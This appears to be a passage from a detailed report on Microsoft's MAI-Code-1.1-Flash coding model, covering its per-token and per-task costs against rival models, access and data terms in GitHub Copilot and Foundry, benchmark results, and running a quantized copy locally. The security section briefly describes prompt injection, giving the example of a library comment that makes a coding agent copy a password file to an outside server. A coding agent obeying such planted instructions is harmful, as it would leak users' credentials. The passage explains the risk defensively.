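The August model was never cheaper per token than Luna, which OpenAI already offered at the same price. It was cheaper than the June model and the two rivals in Microsoft's card. Luna's July 30 prices were for OpenAI's own service, and GitHub listed Luna at the same rates in Copilot by late October.

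### What rivals charge now

OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on September 22 at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Anthropic matched those prices on October 7 with Haiku 5.5, a tenth of what it charged for Haiku 4.5. Copilot offered both models by late October. The session of 50,000 input and 10,000 output tokens costs 1 credit on either model, less than half of what it costs on MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

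Some models cost more when a request is long. These were the prices in Copilot on November 24:

| Model | Input tokens in the request | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August model | Any number | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Up to 200K | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Over 200K | $0.40 | $0.04 | $1.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Up to 272K | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
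| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Up to 100K | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Over 100K | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 |

Haiku 5.5 costs more than twice as much as the August model for requests above 100,000 input tokens. Past that limit, Haiku's higher price applies to the whole request, so the input costs 1 credit at 100,000 tokens and just over 5 at 101,000. A request with 150,000 new input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs about 8 credits on Haiku 5.5, 3.2 on the August model and 1.6 on GPT-6 Luna, excluding storage fees.

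The limit applies to each request, not to the session. The ten-step tax repair stays in the cheaper tier because its longest request has 47,000 tokens, even though its requests total 335,000. Anthropic says about 90% of requests to earlier Haiku models had no more than 100,000 tokens (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5*). But that figure covers all uses of Haiku, including short jobs such as sorting customer messages. An agent that has spent an hour in a large codebase is much more likely to exceed the limit.

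Haiku 5.5 also splits text into smaller pieces than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the same long prompt takes about 1.25 times as many tokens on the new model. In Haiku 4.5 tokens, the new prices are equivalent to about $0.125 and $0.625, and the 100,000-token limit is equivalent to about 80,000.

GPT-6 Luna's price goes up only at 272,000 input tokens, which is more than the August model can accept, so GPT-6 Luna is cheaper per token for any request the August model can handle.

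### Why the cheapest token may not give the cheapest task

GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5 have identical prices for requests up to 100,000 tokens, but in Microsoft's tests a task cost about three times as much on Haiku. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the company's newer MAI Code 2 Flash cost 65% as much per task as Luna and 20% as much as Haiku. In *微软编程 AI 模型*, 吴 (2026) gives the MAI model's cost as $0.052 per task. Together, these figures imply about $0.08 for Luna and $0.26 for Haiku. Luna and Haiku solved nearly the same share of tasks, 55.1% and 53.9%.

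Microsoft hasn't explained the difference. Haiku may have reasoned at greater length or taken more steps, and its smaller tokens would add to the count. Some requests may also have crossed the 100,000-token limit.

Larger models show the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5 costs exactly twice as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol in every category, but 吴 gives its average cost per task as $6.306, more than eight times Sol's $0.761. Opus must therefore have used about four times as many tokens if the mix of input and output was similar. Aleinikov (2026) notes in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* that Microsoft ran these tests at maximum reasoning, a setting that most developers wouldn't use for everyday work and that may have widened the gap.

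The reasoning setting can change the cost of a task far more than the choice between two small models. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each of its effort levels. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest level and 3.4 cents at the highest, a 36-fold difference at the same token prices.

GPT-6 Luna would have to use 2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as the August model to cost as much per task, depending on the mix of input (2 times) and output (2.4 times). No one appears to have published token counts for both models on the same tasks. The evidence on token use is mixed for the older GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs the same per token as the August model. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote more per turn than the June model in Xu's July study, but it used fewer tokens than the August model in the VISTA test.

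I suspect GPT-6 Luna is cheaper than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash for most work in Copilot. It costs at most half as much per token and scored higher on Terminal-Bench, though in a different harness. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash would have to use far fewer tokens to make up for both. A team can find out by trying both models on its own tasks, since Copilot reports the credits each session uses.

Promotional prices are another reason to recheck the cost periodically. The $0.052 for MAI Code 2 Flash includes a 50% discount. At full price, its tasks would cost about 30% more than GPT-6 Luna's in the same tests, instead of 35% less.

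### Why Microsoft could cut the price

Microsoft AI attributes the cut to "better training and serving efficiency", without saying how much each contributed. Better training can reduce the number of tokens a task needs, but it doesn't by itself make each token cheaper to produce, and the number of active parameters hasn't changed. If the cost per token really fell 73%, most of the savings would therefore have to come from serving changes like those that could make the model stream faster, or from fuller use of each chip.

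Alternatively, Microsoft's costs may have fallen by less than 73% and it accepted a lower margin. The June model cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for input, cached input and output. The August model costs the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price OpenAI had cut less than two weeks earlier. Two such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and they suggest that Microsoft considered competitors' prices before its own costs. The model card for the August release still lists the price as "To be finalized", which would fit a late decision, though Microsoft may have forgotten to update the card.

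OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, far more than its reported savings explain. It said that engineering work had reduced the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if those gains are separate and apply fully to Luna, together they save only about 30%. The rest of the cut came from savings that OpenAI didn't quantify, a lower margin, or both. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download and run.

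Microsoft has not published what it costs to serve either coding model, how busy its chips are or what it earns per token. It could be making a profit at $0.20 and $1.20, or selling below cost to keep developers in Copilot. It has an incentive to accept a thin margin, because it doesn't have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for requests that go to its own model.

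## Getting access in GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry

Every Copilot plan includes MAI-Code-1.1-Flash until December 18, when GitHub will remove it. Users on paid plans can select it by name, while Free and Student users get it only when Copilot's Auto setting selects it. In a company, an administrator has to turn it on first. Microsoft also lists the model in its Foundry cloud service, but doesn't appear to have published a price there.

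### Plans and clients

GitHub made the model selectable on the Copilot Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. People on Free and Student can't be sure of getting it for a particular task, so they can't easily compare it with another model.

On the paid plans, the model appears in the model picker (the menu for choosing a model) in ten places:

- **Code editors:** VS Code, Visual Studio, the JetBrains editors, Eclipse and Xcode.
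- **GitHub's website and apps:** Copilot Chat on the website, GitHub Mobile and the GitHub Copilot app.
- **Agents outside an editor:** the Copilot CLI and the Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers instead of the developer's computer.

For Copilot Business and Enterprise, the policy that controls MAI-Code-1.1-Flash was off by default, so nobody in a company could select the model until an administrator enabled it in Copilot's settings. A company that never enabled it has little reason to do so now, unless it wants a baseline for a trial.

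GitHub has since reversed that default. When it released MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash in November, it said that new models now turn on automatically unless an administrator has switched off the global default or disabled the model. Developers are therefore less likely to find a new model missing, but a company that wants to review each model's terms before anyone uses it has to switch off the global default in advance.

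### If the model is missing

A model that a user can't select is usually just absent from the picker, with no explanation. The likely reason depends on who can't see it:

| Who can't see it | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on a Free or Student plan | The plan offers it only through Auto | Use Auto, or try MAI Code 2 Flash |
| Everyone in a company | The policy is off | Ask an administrator to enable it |
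| One person in a company that has enabled it | The person is signed in to a different account, or has a seat from another organization | Check which account and organization provide Copilot |
| Someone who can see it on GitHub's website but not in an editor | The editor or its Copilot extension may be out of date | Update both and restart |
| Everyone, after December 18 | GitHub has removed it | Switch to another model |

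An administrator can check the policy by opening their own Copilot settings and confirming that it is enabled for that specific model, as GitHub advised when it replaced the June model. The model should then appear in the Copilot Chat picker in VS Code and on GitHub's website. If the administrator sees it in both places but a colleague doesn't, the policy is probably not the problem.

If the model is in the picker but requests to it fail, the account may have reached its spending limit. People who bought an individual plan through Apple's or Google's app store can't buy extra credits there, according to GitHub's *How model pricing works*. They also need a payment method on their GitHub account.

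### Microsoft Foundry and other hosts

Microsoft AI lists MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as a preview in Foundry, although GitHub lists it as generally available in Copilot. Microsoft usually doesn't guarantee uptime for previews, so they are a poor basis for a product that customers depend on.

The listing gives the same 256K context as in Copilot and a limit of 64,000 output tokens, presumably per response. The limit should rarely matter, since the model averaged 17,000 tokens for an entire task on Terminal-Bench. If output counts toward the context, as it does for most models, a request that reserves all 64,000 tokens leaves about 192,000 for instructions and files.

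Outside developers can probably send requests to the model from their own programs through an API. Microsoft AI describes it as a "chat completion" model, which takes a list of messages and returns the next one, and says customers can deploy it. But much of that description is standard wording for models that Microsoft sells through Azure, its cloud platform, and the model card lists only Copilot as a distribution channel. Before relying on the API, developers may want to confirm that their Azure account can deploy the model.

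Microsoft's *Foundry Models定價*, the Taiwanese edition of its Foundry price list, includes MAI-Thinking-1 and a security model, MAI-Cyber-1 Flash, but no MAI coding model. Copilot's rates may not apply in Foundry, so a company should get a price from Azure before building on MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

A developer who uses the API also has to supply a harness, and the model may do worse in that harness than in Copilot's. For a script that only needs to run coding tasks, the Copilot SDK is probably a better choice because it works through a Copilot subscription.

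No other company appears to host MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Microsoft has promised to release MAI Code 2 Flash on OpenRouter, Vercel, Hermes, OpenCode and Kilo, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash*, but it gave no dates. For now, MAI Code 2 Flash is available outside Copilot only as a limited-access preview in Foundry.

### Terms and customer data

The applicable contract depends on who sold the subscription. For customers who bought Copilot from GitHub, Microsoft lists GitHub's customer agreement or terms of service, and its generative AI terms. Customers who bought it from Microsoft are covered by their Microsoft license agreement and the product terms for GitHub. Both groups must follow GitHub's acceptable use policies and Microsoft's code of conduct for enterprise AI. Microsoft warns that other products containing the model may have different terms, so approval for Copilot may not cover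 Foundry.

The card also links to the public data summary, where readers can look up the sources of the training data. Microsoft lists only English as a supported language. A team that writes its requests or documentation in another language should test the model on them before relying on it.

According to GitHub, the June model's ban on training with Business and Enterprise data also applied to the August model as of September. But GitHub may train on the prompts, suggestions and code snippets of Free, Pro, Pro+ and Max users, which is much more than the "aggregated usage signals" that Xu mentioned. Those users can opt out in their settings. A freelancer who uses a Pro plan for a client's private code may want to check that setting first.

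GitHub runs the August model in its own Azure tenant (an area of the cloud that it controls). Requests to Claude models may go to Amazon, Anthropic or Google, so a company that has approved only Microsoft as a supplier may find the August model easier to accept.

How long anyone keeps the data is less clear. GitHub describes zero data retention agreements for OpenAI's models, xAI's Grok and Moonshot AI's Kimi, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers. For MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, it refers readers to Microsoft's general documentation on Foundry. Microsoft may not store the data, but a company that requires zero retention should get a written answer from its GitHub account manager.

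### Three security tests without scores

Microsoft says it tested the August model on CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo to check that the model withstands security threats and avoids adding vulnerabilities to code. The card doesn't include the results, describe the individual tests or specify which versions Microsoft used.

CyberSecEval is a set of tests from Meta. Its first version measured how often a model writes insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. Later versions added other risks, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an attacker could use a comment in a downloaded library to make a coding agent copy a password file to an outside server.

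CyberBench is probably the 2024 benchmark of that name, which tests how much a model knows about security and how well it processes text on the subject, with tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions and summarizing reports. A high score would not show that a model writes safe code.

SecRepo is most likely short for SecRepoBench, in which a model fills in missing code in a real C or C++ project. The benchmark checks that the program works and that the new code doesn't contain a known kind of vulnerability. Of the three tests, this is the closest to what Copilot users do, so I would most like to see its score.

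Without scores, an administrator can't tell whether the August model writes insecure code more or less often than its rivals. Microsoft ran some of its other safety tests with filters and classifiers switched on, so those results may not hold for someone who runs the model without them. It makes sense to scan and review the model's code as you would a new colleague's.

### Two models removed in about 100 days

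GitHub has replaced Microsoft's small coding models quickly:

| | June model | August model |
|---|---|---|
| Release in Copilot | June 2 | August 11 |
| Release of its successor | August 11 | November 17 |
| Removal from Copilot | September 10 | December 18 |
| Total time in Copilot | 100 days | 129 days |

Both times, users had about a month to switch after the successor came out. Companies had access to the June model for only 76 days, starting on June 26, which is hardly long enough to approve a model, test it and train people to use it.

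On July 31, GitHub (2026) announced that on September 1 it would remove Raptor mini, an OpenAI model that Microsoft had fine-tuned. It suggested the June model as a replacement. A team that switched to it on the deadline had to switch again nine days later.

As of December 5, the August model is still available in Copilot. GitHub's December 18 removal date does not apply to Foundry, where Microsoft's listing gives no end date. A team that needs this model after that date could try Foundry.

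### MAI Code 2 Flash and MAI Code 2

MAI Code 2 Flash, the closer replacement, is available on all the plans and in the same ten places as the August model. GitHub's announcement doesn't limit Free and Student users to Auto this time.

Microsoft compared MAI Code 2 Flash with Claude Haiku 5.5 on three benchmarks: DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Atlas. MAI Code 2 Flash passed an average of 61.0% of the tasks and Haiku passed 53.9%, according to 吴. Microsoft's product page calls this "12% higher performance" at a fifth of the cost. The two averages differ by 7.1 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 13%.

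MAI-Code-1.1-Flash costs a fifth as much per task as Haiku only with the 50% discount. At full price, a task would cost about 10 cents, two fifths of the cost on Haiku. That is still much cheaper, if Haiku uses as many tokens in ordinary work as it did in Microsoft's tests at maximum reasoning.

Microsoft's announcement gives no price per token for Flash. For the larger MAI Code 2, Aleinikov reports promotional prices of $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output until May 17, 2027, after which both prices double. Flash's discount may end on the same day, but this seems to be unconfirmed.

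It is unclear how much better MAI Code 2 Flash is than the August model. Microsoft appears to have published no direct comparison, and the average over three benchmarks can't be compared with the August model's 62.9% on Terminal-Bench alone.

MAI Code 2 is meant for harder work, such as changes across many files, and is not available on Free or Student plans. Microsoft AI says it reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price, but that average combines very different results. MAI Code 2 scored higher than Opus on Terminal-Bench, 84.6% to 78.7%, but lower on SWE-Atlas, 43.1% to 57.5%. Aleinikov associates SWE-Atlas with complex work across a whole repository. The Terminal-Bench win is doubtful, because Vals AI measured 87.6% for Opus in a different harness. Aleinikov also notes that Microsoft has not yet tuned MAI Code 2 for agents that work alone for long periods.

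### Switching before December 18

When a model is removed, settings and scripts that name it are more likely to cause trouble than the menu, where users will notice that it is gone. GitHub did not explain in its notice about the June model whether a request for a removed model fails or goes to another one, so it is safer to assume that it fails.

1. **Find every place that names the model.** Search repositories and build scripts for "MAI-Code-1.1-Flash" and for similar spellings, since the identifier in a script may differ from the name in the menu. Check Copilot CLI commands, programs that use the Copilot SDK, and VS Code's prompt files and custom agents, all of which can specify a model.
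2. **Make sure the replacement is available.** In a company, an administrator should check the policy for MAI Code 2 Flash, especially if the company has switched off the global default. It also makes sense to check that GitHub hasn't scheduled the replacement for removal.
3. **Try it on real work.** Run a few routine tasks and every automated job with the new model, and compare the results and the credits used. This needs to happen while the August model is still there for comparison.
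4. **Keep the model's name in one place.** If ten scripts read the name from a shared setting, the next switch takes one edit instead of ten.
5. **Give someone the job of reading GitHub's changelog.** Recent notices have come about a month ahead. GitHub announced on September 3, for example, that it would remove four models on October 2. A check every two weeks leaves at least two weeks to act.

Auto avoids most of this work because GitHub keeps its list of models up to date. However, the model can change between sessions, and so can the cost and code quality. That is fine for everyday questions in the editor, but an automated job that has to behave the same way every night should specify a model. GitHub removes the old model from Copilot's settings automatically.

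## Running the model on a PC

Since October 7, developers have been able to download a smaller version of the August model and run it on their own computers, but it needs far more memory than most PCs have. On a suitable laptop, which costs about $5,900, it writes about 51 tokens per second. In Microsoft's tests, it programmed about as well as the cloud version. Privacy and control are better reasons to run the model locally than saving money, because the cloud version is so cheap that the laptop would have to run the model almost nonstop to pay for itself within two years.

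### From 276 GB to 53 GB

At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 138 billion parameters take up 276 GB. The local version takes up 53 GB, according to Vijayan (2026), in *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs*. Microsoft shrank it by quantization, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits:

53 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 138 billion parameters ≈ 3.1 bits per parameter

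Three bits can represent only eight values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits. Quantization methods therefore usually split the parameters into small groups and give each group its own scale. If the parameters in one group run from −0.35 to 0.35, the eight available values lie 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.137 becomes 0.15. A narrower range puts the values closer together and makes the rounding errors smaller.

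Microsoft used mixed precision, which gives some parts of the network more bits than others. Engineers normally assign the extra bits to the parts where rounding does the most harm.

Small errors matter in code, where one wrong character can break a program or a tool call. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, a guide to running another mixture-of-experts model at home, gives an idea of how much compression changes a model's output. On coding text, the 4-bit version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 97.6% of the time, and the 2-bit version's did so 91.2% of the time. Many of the mismatches are harmless, such as a different variable name. Microsoft has published no such figure for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, but it has run the local version on the two coding benchmarks.

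### Did the local version beat the cloud version?

Microsoft AI promised "comparable coding performance" on SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores behind that claim appear in a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다*, whose headline announces that the local version overtook the cloud version on the terminal test:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
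|---|---|---|
| Cloud version | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| Local version | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 32.0% | 23.6% |

The headline is correct about the scores, but the local version led by three tasks out of 89. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance nearly two times in three. Rounding a model's parameters is also unlikely to improve it.

On SWE-Bench Verified, the local version solved nine fewer of the 500 bugs, which could be chance. Within two standard errors, the true change could be anything from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 4. "Comparable" is therefore a fair description, though a loss of a few points remains possible.

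Microsoft tested the local version on October 5, and the cloud scores are identical to those it published in August. If it didn't rerun the cloud version, changes to the harness in between could have affected the comparison.

Microsoft tested a quantized copy of GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The gap of nearly 40 points is much too large to be due to chance. It may partly reflect an unfavorable reasoning setting or unfamiliar tools, since Microsoft trained only its own model in Copilot's harness.

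### What has to fit in memory

All the weights (the stored parameters) have to stay in memory, along with the model's KV (key-value) cache. For each token it processes, the model calculates lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when generating later tokens. Storing them means it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token, but the cache grows with the length of the text.

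At the full 256K context, memory use peaks at 75.5 GB, according to 송. On a PC with 128 GB, that gives this budget:

| Use | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights | 53 GB |
| KV cache, runtime (the program that runs the model) and working space | 22.5 GB |
| Left for Windows and other programs | 52.5 GB |

If the cache filled the entire 22.5 GB, each token of context would need about 86 kilobytes. The real figure must be lower, because the runtime needs some of that space. Cutting the context from 256K to 32K could save up to about 20 GB.

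Microsoft AI recommends more than 120 GB of memory "for best performance". A developer needs some of it for an editor, a browser and the project's tests. A PC with 96 GB could probably run the model, especially with a shorter context, but one with 64 GB would have very little to spare.

The kind of memory also matters. Microsoft designed the local version for PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark, where the processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. In most other powerful PCs, the graphics card has its own, much smaller memory.

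El Bruno (2026), in *Local AI in GitHub Copilot*, describes running the model on a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory and four Nvidia T4 cards with 16 GB each. The weights took up 52 GB of the cards' 64 GB, and the program ran out of memory when reserving space for the cache. The program started after he shortened the context, moved the cache to ordinary memory and let the software set how much of the model to put on the cards.

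He suggests that anyone who gets the same error open Settings > Model providers > Windows ML in the Copilot app, set "Parallel slots" to 1 and reduce the context size to 32,768 tokens, or 16,384 if that is still too much. The app also couldn't find `llama-server`, the program that runs the model, which is included in the free llama.cpp software. He had to install llama.cpp, update a Microsoft runtime library and set `LLAMACPP_SERVER_PATH` to the location of `llama-server`.

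A context of 32,768 tokens is tight for agentic coding. The last request in the ten-step repair of the shop's sales tax code was 47,000 tokens long, so Copilot would have to drop or summarize part of the record.

### How fast it runs

Reading the active parameters from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, sets a ceiling on speed:

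maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

At 3.1 bits each, the 5 billion active parameters take up 1.9 GB, which the PC has to read for each token. A PC that reads 250 GB per second, a round number for illustration, could therefore generate at most 130 tokens per second. With 16-bit parameters, the limit would be 25 tokens per second. A dense model of the same total size, also at 3.1 bits, would have to read all 53 GB for each token, which would limit it to less than 5 tokens per second.

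송 gives 6.8 billion active parameters, while Microsoft's August card gives 5 billion. The higher figure would lower the first limit to about 96 tokens per second. The two figures may cover different parts of the network.

The chip also has to read the KV cache. With 120,000 tokens of context, that could add up to 10 GB of reads for each token generated, five times as much as the parameters. A model that answers short questions quickly can therefore slow down a lot late in a long task.

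Speculative decoding recovers some of the lost speed. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model keeps the tokens before the first mistake and replaces the wrong token with its own, and the draft model continues from there. If the draft model predicts four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being right, a pass yields an average of 3.4 tokens instead of one. The method suits code because much of it is predictable, such as closing brackets and repeated names.

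The speedup is smaller than 3.4 times, because the draft model takes time too. In a mixture of experts, the tokens being checked may also need different experts, in which case the chip reads more parameters in each pass. With standard checking rules, speculative decoding doesn't make the answers worse, because the main model still checks every token.

With all of this in place, Microsoft measured a median of 51.12 tokens per second on an RTX Spark PC with 120,000 tokens of input. Vijayan doesn't give the speed for shorter inputs, which is probably higher. At 51 tokens per second, the PC would take just under three minutes to write 8,600 tokens, the cloud version's average on SWE-Bench Verified.

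송 reports that the model processes input at 923.5 tokens per second with a 64K context and 769.8 with 128K. At the slower speed, a developer who pastes in 128,000 tokens would wait nearly three minutes for the first word of the answer. After that, the model only has to process new input, as long as the cache stays in memory.

At these speeds, the ten-step tax repair would take about 40 seconds of reading and 195 seconds of writing, or roughly four minutes, plus the time to run the tests. Microsoft hasn't published the cloud version's speed, so it is unclear how much longer this is than the same repair would take in Copilot.

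Older hardware can be much slower. On El Bruno's four T4 cards, the model took 95 seconds to answer a greeting. Part of the delay probably came from processing Copilot's instructions, which accompany even a one-word message.

### Dividing the work between PC and cloud

Copilot is supposed to automatically route each task to the PC or the cloud. In *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*, Nikoletich and Schaefer (2026) announced this feature for "the end of the month" (October), starting with RTX Spark PCs. The feature extends Project HydraFusion, GitHub's system for choosing one or more models for each task.

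Users can let Auto choose or select the local model themselves. According to 송, Auto considers what each model already has in its cache. This matters because a model that takes over mid-session has to read the whole record first. Reading a 60,000-token record takes more than a minute on the PC, or costs about 1.2 cents in the cloud at the August model's price.

Microsoft AI promised experimental access in the Copilot app, the Copilot CLI and VS Code by the end of October. The app had it by November 4, when El Bruno published his account and Vijayan showed the model searching a project for unused code and planning a cleanup. It is unclear whether access in the app came before the deadline, or whether the CLI and VS Code have it yet.

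El Bruno selected the local model by hand, and no one appears to have published a test of how well Auto chooses between the PC and the cloud. Until someone does, a developer who needs a task to stay on the PC should select the local model by name.

### Why local doesn't mean offline

Even with a local model, Copilot can still contact GitHub, and the agent's tools can still use the internet.

The Copilot CLI has worked with local models since April and has a separate offline mode, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026). BYOK, or "bring your own key", means using an account with another model provider. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot CLI review* found that the CLI ran without a GitHub account and never fell back on GitHub's models, but it still sent usage data to GitHub and updated itself by default. Offline mode stopped it from sending usage data.

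Brethof AI connected the CLI to Ollama, a program for running models locally, but the model Ollama used ran in the cloud. Code can therefore leave the computer even when Copilot connects only to a program on the same machine.

The agent's commands are a separate risk, because installing a library downloads code to the PC and a test may call an outside service. In October, GitHub (2026) released local sandboxing, which limits the files, networks and passwords that an agent's commands can reach. The limits apply with any model, and a company can enforce them for all its developers.

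To keep code on the PC, a developer therefore needs a model that runs locally, Copilot's offline mode, and a sandbox that blocks network access. The developer can check that everything works offline by disconnecting the computer and running a typical task.

### The download, its license and image input

El Bruno says the official place for model releases and feedback is Microsoft's MAI-Code repository on GitHub. Copies from other sources may be quantized differently, so Microsoft's benchmark scores may not apply to them.

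The license is less clear. Microsoft's August card came out two months before the download and lists only the terms of products such as Copilot. Those terms may not cover modifying the model, building it into a product or passing it on to customers, so a company should read the license that comes with the files before doing any of these.

It is also unclear whether the local version accepts images. GitHub announced image input for the version in Copilot, but Microsoft's October update covers only coding and context length. In llama.cpp, the part of a model that reads images usually comes as a separate file, which also takes up memory. A quick test is to attach a screenshot containing an unusual word and ask the model what the screenshot says. This is worth trying before buying a PC mainly to turn designs into code.

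### When would the PC pay for itself?

The Surface Laptop Ultra with 128 GB of memory costs $5,899.99, according to Windows Central's *Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark preorders are live*. The same laptop with 32 GB, which can't hold the model, costs $3,699.99. Someone who would otherwise buy the cheaper one pays $2,200 more to run the model.

Microsoft AI charges nothing for using the model locally. In the cloud, the ten-step tax repair costs 2.7 cents at list price. The table shows how long it would take to recover the cost of the laptop at three levels of use:

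| Tasks like the tax repair | Cloud cost per month | To recover $5,900 | To recover $2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a day, 21 days a month | $11 | 43 years | 16 years |
| 100 a day, 21 days a month | $57 | 9 years | 3 years |
| 360 a day, 30 days a month | $292 | 20 months | 8 months |

At four minutes each, 100 tasks a day would take the laptop nearly seven hours, and 360 would take all 24. The last row is therefore close to the laptop's daily limit if it handles one task at a time, with no time left for running tests. The estimates also leave out electricity.

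The cloud can be cheaper still. A Copilot Business seat includes enough credits for about 700 of these tasks a month, so the developer in the first row would save nothing. With GPT-6 Luna, the same number of tokens would cost about 1.3 cents, so it would take more than twice as long to recover the cost.

After December 18, Foundry will be the only cloud service offering this exact model. Its price there is unclear, but LLM Reference's *MAI-Code-1-Flash on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) listed the June model at the same rates as in Copilot, so it is reasonable to assume that the August model's rates will also match.

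Very few people would save money by buying this laptop just to run the model. Privacy can justify the expense for someone whose contract forbids sending code to an outside service, or who works on a network with no internet connection. The added privacy is worth less to a company that already keeps its code on GitHub and accepts Microsoft's terms.

The monthly allowance also doesn't apply when the model runs locally. A developer can have an agent try ten different ways of making the same repair overnight without worrying about usage charges, though the attempts will run slowly on a laptop.

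A team that downloads the model can also keep using the version it has tested after GitHub removes it. GitHub removed the June model after 100 days and will soon remove the August model. It is unclear whether the Copilot app will still offer the local version after December 18. If it doesn't, the Copilot CLI should still be able to connect to the model through `llama-server`.
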